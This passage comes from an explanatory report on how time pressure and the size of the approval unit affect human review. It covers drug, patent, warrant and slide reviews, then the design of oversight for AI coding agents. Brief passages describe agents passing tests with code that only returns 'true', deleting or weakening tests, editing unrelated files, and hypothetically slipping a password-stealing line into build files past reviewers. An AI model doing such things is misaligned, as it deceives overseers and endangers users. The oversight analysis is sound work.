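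These findings rest on what respondents remember and believe. Only 9 percent of the people contacted responded, and those who were annoyed about reviewing may have been more likely to take part. Respondents also had to compare their work now with their work before AI, when other things at the company may have been different too. And a strategy can feel helpful to reviewers because it makes reviewing less tiresome, even if it doesn't help them find more faults.

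The interviews and the survey sometimes produced conflicting results. For example, interviewees complained that code authors increasingly ignored their comments, while survey respondents said this happened less often than before. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy workloads, and many worked on old code that AI tools handle badly, so both groups may have described their own experience accurately.

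### Author, difficulty, urgency and size

A project's records might include a 15-line fix that an experienced developer wrote during an outage and a colleague approved in ten minutes, as well as a 600-line feature from a newcomer that took a week to approve. If the fix later causes another outage, the records will include a small, fast review that missed a serious fault. The quick approval might be to blame, but emergency fixes also tend to involve fragile parts of a system, where any change is risky.

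Researchers can try to compare similar patches, but only by using what the records contain. Kudrjavets and colleagues couldn't separate bug fixes from new features, because most of the projects didn't label them consistently. Rigby and colleagues tried several measures of a patch's complexity, such as the number of files it changed, and found that all of them rose with its length. They used length in place of these measures, so their result for doubling a patch's length includes the effect of the extra complexity.

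Merge time also varies with the organisation that owns the project. In the data from Kudrjavets and colleagues, pull requests in projects owned by companies such as Microsoft and Facebook had a median of 43 lines and took about 14 hours to merge. In other projects the medians were 20 lines and 17 hours. Within each group, larger pull requests took slightly longer, so the faster merging in company projects probably has more to do with paid staff and deadlines than with the size of the changes.

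Reviewers also read more or less closely depending on who submitted the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to read less closely when a colleague had a good track record. The interviewee can no longer tell how much of the code that colleague has looked at, and now treats every pull request as if an intern had written it. A quick approval in older records may therefore reflect a sensible judgement about the author. That is less likely when an agent wrote the code and the person submitting it barely read it, so lessons from the older records may not apply to agents' code.

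A company could isolate the effect of size by splitting up a random half of its agents' 800-line changes before review, then counting the bugs later traced to the split and unsplit changes. Reviewers would need the same total time for both groups, or the comparison would again mix the effects of size and speed.

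## What deadlines and quotas do to official approvals

Few companies have run an experiment like that on their own reviewers, but governments sometimes come close by accident. Officials who decide on drug and patent applications often work to time limits set by others, and their agencies keep dated records of each decision. When a limit changes, researchers can check whether the decisions change too. Each official still decides on one application at a time, so researchers can use these records to study time pressure but can learn little from them about the size of the approval unit.

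### The drug review clock

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For two decades before 1992 the agency had no deadline for these reviews, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it took too long. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had six months to review priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no satisfactory remedy or clearly improve on existing treatments. It had 12 months for other drugs, reduced to ten after 1997.

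The FDA aimed to finish 90% of its reviews on time and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short. Once a drug had missed its deadline, finishing its review no longer counted toward the goal, so the agency had less reason to hurry.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Before 1993, neither the tenth nor the twelfth month of review stood out. Under a 12-month deadline, approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to ten months, they bunched in the tenth.

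It is hard to explain that shift by anything except the deadline. Whether the hurried approvals were worse is much more disputed.

### Two counts of unsafe drugs

The dispute began in March 2008 with a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. They looked for drugs that had left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, these problems affected 14 of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and 7 of the other 216.

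The FDA said its own records of approval times were different. Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. The agency then published a list of 314 drugs, including withdrawals and warnings through the end of 2007.

| | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
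|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn: either problem | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) | 5.0 (2.0 to 12.9) |
| FDA: either problem | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) | 1.5 (0.7 to 3.2) |
| FDA: withdrawals | 5 of 88 (6%) | 6 of 226 (3%) | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) |
| FDA: new boxed warnings | 10 of 88 (11%) | 19 of 226 (8%) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a problem in the first group by the odds in the second. For the FDA's withdrawals it is

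$$\frac{5/83}{6/220}\approx 2.2$$

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios and intervals in the table are calculated directly from the counts, without adjusting for other differences between the drugs. All three of the FDA's intervals include 1, and the agency's own tests found no significant difference in withdrawals (p = 0.19) or warnings (p = 0.395).

The two sides report nearly the same rate of problems, 14 or 15 percent, for drugs approved just before a deadline. They disagree about the other drugs, for which the FDA's list gives a rate of 10 percent and the other side reports 3 percent.

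The size of the gap may depend partly on when the counting stops. In the FDA's list, 13 of the 19 boxed warnings on other drugs date from 2005 to 2007, compared with four of the ten on near-deadline drugs. If the count had stopped at the end of 2004, each group would have had six warnings, or about 7 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others. The longer count includes more information, but also warnings that nobody could have written at the time of approval.

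With so few events, small decisions about the data greatly affect the results. If two of the five near-deadline withdrawals had fallen outside the window, the withdrawal rate would have been 3.5 percent in both groups. The FDA also counted two ingredients of the antibiotic Trovan as two drugs, although they shared an approval date and a warning date.

### The 2012 follow-up and its critics

In their later paper, Carpenter and colleagues compared the safety records of 337 drugs. They controlled for the disease each drug treated, how many earlier drugs treated it, whether the drug had priority, the year of submission and the company's experience. The odds of a boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Both results were statistically significant. The drugs approved just before a deadline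 also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts.

The estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the true effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (Nardinelli had spoken for the FDA's side in 2008) then challenged this analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They write that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the models leave out obvious differences between the drugs. With cleaned data and more controls, they found the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

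A study in the medical journal JAMA offers some support for Carpenter's side. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that, among drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the study found significantly more safety problems in those approved near a deadline. Many of these drugs were also in the earlier data, though, so the study isn't a fully independent test.

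### Haste, or different drugs

Even a solid link between last-minute approvals and harm wouldn't prove that haste caused the harm. The FDA decides which drugs to finish reviewing just before a deadline, and those drugs may differ from the rest in ways the records don't capture.

One possible explanation is that some drugs were more widely used than others. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, it will harm about ten people if 100,000 take the drug and about a hundred if a million do, and doctors are far more likely to notice a hundred cases than ten. The main model in the 2012 paper doesn't adjust for how many people took each drug.

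A withdrawal also doesn't prove that the original approval was wrong, because the trials may have contained no sign of the problem. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of containing no case of it, and then a longer review of the trial data wouldn't find it. Some drugs were withdrawn even after long reviews. The FDA reviewed Duract for 28 months and Posicor for 15, and these two drugs on its list still left the market within a year of approval.

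Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA consults its outside advisers and settles the label's wording. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, some staff said they had to rush labels to finish on time. The records give this explanation limited support. Drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once the FDA had deadlines, but the evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved close to a deadline was significant in only one of two models.

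If this explanation is right, some boxed warnings added years after approval may be ones that a less hurried team would have included at the start. In those cases, the team would have been right to approve the drug, and its mistake would have been leaving the warning off the label.

According to KFF Health News, Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could pick out one drug and show that two more months of review would have changed the outcome. In his later paper, he also accepts that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. The safety records cover only approved drugs, so they can't show how many patients benefited from getting a good drug sooner.

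### Approvals in December

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and just before big national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64 percent of their approvals in December, compared with the 8.3 percent that an even spread across months would give.

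Official deadlines don't explain the December surge well, because each drug's deadline is counted from the date the company applies. For the US deadlines to cause the surge, companies would have to submit many standard applications in February or priority applications in June. The researchers had application dates for some US drugs and found no such pattern. They think regulators like to finish pending work before the new year.

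Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that the December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, which suggests that regulators were not just saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. The result also held after they adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, which partly addresses the popularity problem.

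The paper's best evidence for haste comes from years when regulators had approved few drugs by the end of November. They approved especially many that December, and those drugs had even more side effects than those approved in other Decembers. This is what one would expect if a larger backlog left less time for each drug. But regulators still choose which drugs to finish, and the ones they leave until December could be harder to review in some way that chemical novelty doesn't measure.

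Cohen and colleagues estimate between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They call this a rough calculation and note that it excludes the patients who benefit. If regulators are too cautious for the rest of the year, some December approvals may be good decisions that would otherwise have come too late.

### Patent examiners after a promotion

Patents provide stronger evidence about time, because the US patent office changes its examiners' time allowances for reasons unrelated to any particular application. An examiner searches for earlier inventions and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether the claimed invention is new and not obvious. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allowance by 10 to 15 percent, and five such cuts leave about half the original time.

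A time allowance works like a quota. An examiner allowed 20 hours per application has to finish four in an 80-hour fortnight, and cutting the allowance by 12.5 percent raises that to between four and five.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners in one of the higher grades granted patents at a rate 29 percent higher than those in one of the lower grades. This doesn't show that time is the reason, because the two groups differ in more than their hours.

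Senior examiners differ from new ones partly because some examiners quit. If half of all new examiners grant 50 percent of applications and the other half grant 80 percent, the average for new staff is 65 percent. If the strict half gradually quit, the average for senior staff will be 80 percent, even though no examiner has become more lenient. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2014), Lemley and Sampat had earlier found that experienced examiners grant more patents, with some signs that who stays is not the only reason.

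Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so strict colleagues leaving would not affect the comparison. They found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after a promotion.

Experience is harder to rule out, since every examiner has more of it after a promotion than before. But it builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops on a particular day, so if grants rise at each promotion, the cut in hours is a more natural explanation than slow learning. Something else could still change on the same day, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

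The extra patents that examiners grant after promotion seem to include more mistakes, according to a description of Frakes and Wasserman's research on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. The increase in grants alone doesn't show this, because junior examiners may reject too many good inventions and stop doing so once promoted. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at what happened when somebody later challenged the patents in the United States, and at what foreign patent offices decided about the same inventions. Both measures suggested more mistakes. Foreign offices apply different laws, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake. But those laws don't change when an American examiner is promoted, so they can't easily explain an increase in disagreements afterwards.

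Applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners, so the shortage of time seems to have produced wrong approvals without many extra wrong rejections. Frakes and Wasserman trace this to the law, which presumes that an application meets the requirements unless the examiner can show otherwise. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

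The researchers also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the share of applications granted by 19 percentage points. The patent office has never tried this. The data do cover top-grade examiners' doubled hours, since the most junior staff already get roughly that much time, but doubling a junior examiner's hours would go beyond anything the researchers observed. They calculated that the extra work would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents.

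### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer gives the reasons for the search in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether they are good enough. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines more than 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically over three years. The court software recorded when judges opened and decided each one.

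The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten warrants within 60 seconds. They approved over 93 percent of warrants when first submitted and 98 percent eventually.

At a normal pace, a person can read about 800 words in three minutes. After taking the length and complexity of the applications into account, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had not read many of the approved ones carefully, or hadn't read all of them, or both. A judge who has seen hundreds of similar drug cases could reasonably skip the standard paragraphs and go to the facts, but this is harder to justify when the whole review takes under a minute.

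In 1985, Van Duizend and colleagues published observations of 84 warrant proceedings, which had a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. Electronic forms therefore don't seem to be the cause of short reviews.

As with action prompts, readers can conclude little from the approval rate alone, because nobody knows how many applications deserved approval. The gap between 93 and 98 percent may exist because judges sent back weak applications and got better ones, or because officers kept trying until somebody approved the application.

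The researchers looked for mistakes directly by reading a random sample of approved warrants, and found some in which the review had clearly failed. These failures are better evidence of wrong approvals than review times are, but they don't show whether the judges would have caught the problems with ten minutes instead of three.

Whether more time would help a reviewer probably depends on the kind of problem. Before police in Louisville killed Breonna Taylor in 2020, a judge had signed five warrants in 12 minutes, including a no-knock warrant for her home. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the affidavit contained little or no evidence that she or her boyfriend was dangerous enough to justify entering without knocking, which a slower reader could have noticed. They also write that investigators later found that officers had lied under oath. A judge can read a false statement several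 times without learning that it is false, just as a developer can study an action prompt without learning where a file came from if the prompt leaves that out.

The Utah judges had no deadline that the researchers could change or compare, but some judges took much longer than others. If applications went to whichever judge was on duty, researchers could study the effect of time by comparing how often searches approved by fast and slow judges turned up what the police were looking for. The comparison wouldn't work if officers could take their weakest applications to the fastest judge, a practice known as judge shopping. Even a fair comparison might reflect the judges' attitudes to the police more than the time they spent on each application.

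### Where the time limit came from

These studies differ most in what determined the review time, and in how anyone found out that a decision was bad.

| Decision | What changed the time available | How mistakes came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs near official deadlines | The review clock, but the FDA chose which drugs to finish near its end | Withdrawals, warnings and alerts after approval |
| Drugs in December | The calendar and the backlog, but regulators chose which drugs to finish | Reported side effects |
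| Patents | Promotions, whatever the application | Later challenges and the decisions of foreign offices |
| Search warrants | Nothing outside the case that the researchers could use | A sample of warrants that researchers read, and otherwise only the speed of the review |

The patent study is the most likely to have measured an effect of time, because the examiner's hours fell for a reason unrelated to the application under review. The drug studies measure a more serious outcome, since a drug that injures people is worse than a patent that a court later cancels. But they rely on a few dozen withdrawals and warnings, or on side-effect reports that depend on how many people took a drug and whether their doctors reported the harm.

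The concern in the drug and patent studies is that haste leads to too many approvals. The FDA could also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, which sends the work back to the company and poses less risk to the agency's reputation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because people can count approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear. Patent examiners approve an application when they run out of time to review it.

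An insurer's doctor could have an incentive to approve software's refusals without checking them. Suppose software marks 200 medical claims as not covered, and the doctor can either open each file or sign all 200 refusals together. Signing takes seconds, while overruling the software means reading the file and writing down a reason. If the doctor signs them all and ten of the claims were valid, the doctor has wrongly approved ten of the software's decisions, and ten patients have been wrongly refused. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would miss every patient who gave up and paid the bill.

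Review of coding agents has a safer default than patent review, because a command normally doesn't run if its prompt goes unanswered, and an unreviewed pull request stays out of the shared code. But a reviewer who has to clear a queue by a deadline can't leave everything unanswered. Approving takes one click, while rejecting usually requires finding and explaining a fault. Patent examiners face the same imbalance when time runs out.

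## Designs and rules that change the approval unit or the time allowed

Reviewers are less tempted to approve work without reading it when they have a short queue or plenty of time. Most of the designs below shorten the queue, either by sending fewer actions to a person or by replacing many small decisions with one large one. Rules that protect the reviewer's time are much rarer.

### Asking only about consequential actions

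Many products sort actions by risk and ask for approval only for the serious ones. OpenAI's browser agent Operator had three tiers. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, such as placing an order, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: the decision has high stakes, the action is irreversible, the agent's behaviour is unusual, or the user has set a limit.

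Sorting reduces the number of requests. If 40 of the login job's 60 prompts concern edits that the developer could undo in seconds, dropping them leaves 20, and the developer can spend three times as long on each without spending more time overall. They may not use the extra time well. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 took longer over each but approved slightly more of the overreach.

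The sorting can also go wrong because a small action may be dangerous. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that one shell command can do the work of many clicks and carries more authority, but a single click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive action. The invoice file is harder to sort because sending an attachment to an approved auditor looks routine, and only the file's contents make it serious.

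Whether an action is irreversible depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is a minor matter if a backup exists. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse together. These would make more actions safe to run without asking, though they couldn't recall a sent email.

Some users of Claude Code's auto mode add their own tiers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses it for all his coding but checks each review of a colleague's pull request before the agent sends it. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, approves every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, and they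 contain no counts of mistakes. The choices make sense, though, because a message to a colleague is hard to take back.

### Merging low-risk changes without a reviewer

Meta sorts finished code in a similar way. Over a year, a Meta developer's average change roughly doubled in length, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review.

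RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. One model then predicts how likely each change is to cause trouble, a language model reads the code, and automatic tests run. The language model can accept a change only if it classifies every part as a safe type of edit, such as deleting unused code, and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

| Source of the change | Main conditions for automatic merging |
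|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | People have approved the program, so its changes need no separate AI review |
| An AI tool following instructions with a strong safety record | The change ranks in the safest 50% and passes AI review |
| Other AI tools | The change ranks in the safest 20% and passes AI review |
| A person | The author qualifies and the change ranks in the safest 5%, with extra conditions for skipping later human review |

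RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta had to undo these at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have done better than the rest under any kind of review. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest tenth of changes contains 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The incident rate in that tenth is therefore 13.5 times the rate in the other nine-tenths, even if review makes no difference.

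The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100 percent, so this may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could also have people review a random sample of the changes RADAR accepts and count the faults they find.

### Sandboxes

A permission rule determines whether an agent has to ask before acting, while a sandbox limits what its actions can reach. An agent in a sandbox can edit files and run tests for hours without prompting anyone for approval, and nobody has to predict which commands are dangerous.

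The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, recommends running coding agents in a container or virtual machine, blocking network access the task doesn't need, and giving the agent temporary credentials instead of the developer's own. These recommendations are based more on engineering logic than on experiments. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even when the developer reviewing its work is tired.

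Network access can be approved one command at a time. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent lists the sites a command needs, an automatic checker reviews them together with the command, and approval opens those sites for that command only.

Sandboxes don't protect what is inside them, such as the only copy of a file in the project folder. The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox eventually. OWASP lists files that run automatically when someone installs, builds or tests a project. An agent could add a line to one of these files that does nothing harmful in the sandbox but sends passwords to a stranger when it runs on the company's build server. No action prompt would have caught that line, so the reviewer has to find it among the other 800 in the pull request.

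### Standing approvals

A standing approval covers the current action and later ones, either for the rest of the session or indefinitely. A narrow standing approval is easy to judge. For example, someone who lets the agent run the project's tests without asking each time knows roughly what they have accepted, although the tests can change.

Letting the agent run any Python program is very different, because the developer can't reject some programs without withdrawing the permission altogether. The developer is approving many programs at once, before they are written. If the agent runs 30 programs, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being one the developer would have refused, there is a 45 percent chance that the approval covers at least one such program.

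Claude Code ignores allow rules this broad in auto mode, so the checker still reviews the commands they would have allowed. Narrow rules still apply. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode, which could surprise a developer who switches to Manual mode for sensitive work and expects more prompts.

Approvals that a user types into the conversation have tighter limits. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) clears a block only if the user also names the branch, and the approval covers one action unless they say otherwise. A typed prohibition such as "don't push" can be lost if the software drops the message when shortening a long conversation, while a written rule that denies the action still applies.

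Meta's approval of mechanical edits is also a standing approval, but a reviewer can study the program that makes the edits and know what it will do. Edits by a language model vary, so each one goes through the checks separately. An AI tool's standing instructions also qualify only after 60 days with no incidents and few reversals, and each set has a daily limit on automatic merges, up to 2,000 for the busiest sets. At that limit, a mistake that takes three days to surface could be in 6,000 changes, so the damage could still be large despite the cap.

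### A plan first and the result afterwards

Asking reviewers to approve a plan and then the result lets them decide whether the work is worth doing this way before they check whether the agent did it properly. A single review mixes the two questions. Approving the plan first also lets reviewers change the approach while doing so still takes little work. In Claude Code, developers can edit the plan's text before accepting it, so they don't have to accept or reject it as a whole.

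An agent can make mistakes in carrying out a good plan. If the plan has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 78 percent of the time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approving the plan might have led these developers to check the resulting code less carefully.

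According to OWASP, agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and reviewers focused on the request miss those edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' code, though it gives no figures. It recommends that reviewers open every changed file and that an automatic check flag any file outside the expected area. An approved plan could list the expected files, which would make the later code review easier.

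No experiment in this area has compared the two-stage arrangement with a single review of the same work. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code shows that people use the first stage, but not that fewer faults get through the second.

### Splitting and stacking pull requests

Splitting gives the reviewer shorter units that mix fewer purposes, but more decisions to make. Later code often needs earlier code, so stacking bases each pull request on the one before it. For the login job, the first pull request might move some functions into a new file, the second might simplify them and the third might update a library. The reviewer sees only what each one adds, and the author can keep working while the first waits for approval.

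If the reviewer asks for a change to the first pull request, though, the author or the agent may have to rework all the others. Approvals already given higher in the stack then apply to code that has since changed. The reviewer may also feel pressure to accept the first pull request because seven others depend on it, just as a legislator feels pressure to accept a rider to get the rest of a bill passed.

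The evidence for short changes comes mainly from Baum and colleagues' experiment and is better than the evidence for any method of producing them. Di Biase and colleagues found no clear gain in detection from splitting changes, and neither study tested stacks.

Software can also split up changes, for example by looking for links in the code. If a changed line uses a function that another changed line defines, the tool keeps the two lines together, and it puts unlinked changes into separate groups. Tao and Kim tested their tool with students, who did better on questions about changes that it had separated.

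Links in code don't always show which edits serve the same purpose. The two halves of a new password format may be connected only through the stored data, so a tool that relies on code links could separate them even though neither is safe to merge alone. The agent that made the edits may split them better because it has a record of why it made each one. But it would then decide what goes into each unit of its own work under review, and in Câmara and Eguia's model that kind of control let a proposer pass policies that would have failed as one bill. A simple safeguard is to have a program confirm that the pieces add up to the original change, and to show the reviewer the whole change alongside the pieces.

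Mitchell and colleagues recommend making some approval units larger. In their version of batch review, the agent completes a logical piece of work and then shows it as one set of changes, so the person can judge related actions together. This is compatible with Google's advice to keep pull requests small, because the batch replaces dozens of prompts about a few lines each and can still have a single purpose.

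### A legal limit on the reviewer's day

US law limits how much some medical reviewers can check. Cytology screeners check slides under a microscope for abnormal cells, most often in Pap tests for cervical cancer. Nearly all the slides are normal, so a tired screener can easily miss the rare abnormal one. In 1987, newspapers reported on overworked screeners and missed cancers, and the next year Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments.

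Regulations under that law let a screener examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, and require those 100 to take at least eight hours. Someone who screens for h hours, where h is less than eight, has a limit of

$$L=\frac{100\,h}{8}$$

so four hours allows 50 slides. That works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. The regulations call 100 an absolute maximum and forbid laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener and reconsiders it at least every six months. A patent examiner's quota, by contrast, sets the least that a reviewer must get through.

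Regulators had to reconsider how to count slides when machines began selecting which parts people look at. One imaging system selects 22 small areas of each slide. Under federal guidance, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at those areas, as one if they examine the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. A screener who looks only at the selected areas can therefore review 200 slides in a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

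A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later warned that workloads this high might make screeners miss more abnormal slides. It recommended that laboratories using automated screening average no more than 70 slides per screener a day, with regular breaks.

The effect of the cap is hard to isolate because the same reforms also introduced yearly tests of individual screeners on slides with known answers, and required laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of the Pap tests that screeners had called negative. Deaths from cervical cancer had also been falling for decades. Re-examination alone is a weak safeguard against a rare error. If a screener passes 95 slides as normal and one of them isn't, a random tenth will include that slide only about one time in ten.

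A similar cap for code reviewers would need a sensible unit. A limit of ten pull requests a day would encourage people to submit very large ones. A limit on lines would count a line changed to rename a function the same as a line of new password code. The company would also have to decide what happens when a reviewer reaches the limit. Laboratories can hire more screeners or turn work away, but a software team facing a release deadline might merge the remaining changes without reading them.

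Mitchell and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread high-stakes work among several people. They also suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

### Legal requirements for effective oversight

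Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't set a limit on overseers' workload. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

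The article doesn't say how long a decision should take, but too little time could undermine what it does require. A recruiter with ten seconds for each application can't interpret much. The Act is more specific about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, it requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

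These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Data-protection law that has applied since May 2018 restricts decisions made by a machine alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. According to guidance from European regulators, an organisation can't avoid the restriction by adding a "token gesture" of human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The insurer's doctor who signs 200 refusals without opening a file would probably not meet that standard.

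Most approvals in a coding job fall outside both laws, because refactoring a login page isn't usually a high-risk use and doesn't decide anything about a particular person. Where the laws do apply, they define what an overseer must be able to do much more clearly than how to show that the oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues make the same criticism of governance frameworks in general, finding little in them about whether people can realistically meet the demands at each decision.

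### The dispute over ending routine review

Some companies have ruled out human code review entirely. StrongDM, a security software company, gave its AI team the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains that the company's agents used to accumulate errors in long tasks, but that from late 2024 newer models began to build on correct work instead.

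Ordinary tests weren't enough to replace reviewers because the agents cheated, for example by writing code that only returned "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. The team therefore wrote descriptions of what users should be able to do, called scenarios, and often stored them outside the code that the agents could change. A language model estimates what share of the attempts would satisfy a user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs to run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

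This can expose problems that nobody would spot by reading, but it can also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. The month-long login would pass unless some scenario included a wait of more than an hour, followed by a check that the shop had logged the user out. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers.

OpenAI has run a similar experiment with writing code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product built over five months, with every line written by the company's agent, Codex. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The product has daily users inside the company and testers outside it. The experiment shows that agents can build working software of some size, but it had no comparison group to measure what human review adds.

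In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest argument for ending mandatory review. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on it, and earlier research at Microsoft found that it rarely catches deep bugs. Agents can write far more code than people can read. A reviewer who can't keep up approves whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, so the review delays the work without protecting the company. He proposes that a separate agent check the code and a person step in when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

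Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands when reviewing action prompts, which supports his point about approvals that mean little. But reading code is a different task, and Baum and colleagues' participants found between 35 and 59 percent of the faults. Much of his evidence that agents are ready also comes from tests of whether they can fix reported problems, not whether they can notice unreported ones.

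Monperrus acknowledges that the agent writing the code and the agent checking it may have the same blind spots. In that case the second agent adds little protection, so he recommends combining different models.

His proposal is also less radical than the paper's title, because he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and legally regulated code. This puts him closer to Meta than to StrongDM. *Harness Engineering*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly argues that good automation should direct human effort to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

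OWASP wants a developer to approve all AI-generated code before it is merged. On security, it argues that agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them, so tests from the agent that wrote the code are not an independent check. It also insists that every change have a human owner responsible for it. Defra, Britain's environment department, likewise calls human review essential in its guidance and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

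Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach disrupts how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for it. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on people being better at finding bugs. If month-long logins let a thief into customers' accounts, somebody has to answer for the code even if nobody read it. A company could name a responsible person without making them read each change, but that person would take the blame for something they had little chance to prevent.

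In August 2026, members of Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, voted on AI contributions. A proposal to ban them failed badly. Under the winning text, in Debian's *General Resolution*, contributors may use AI but should understand, review and test its output before submitting it. They should also seek agreement, a kind of plan approval, before making large-scale automated changes.

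Debian's statement doesn't require a second reviewer, so the person who prompted the agent may be the only one who reads the result. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out another weakness. It cites an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by the company OX Security, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line, but that there was so much of it that people skipped the kind of review Debian relies on.

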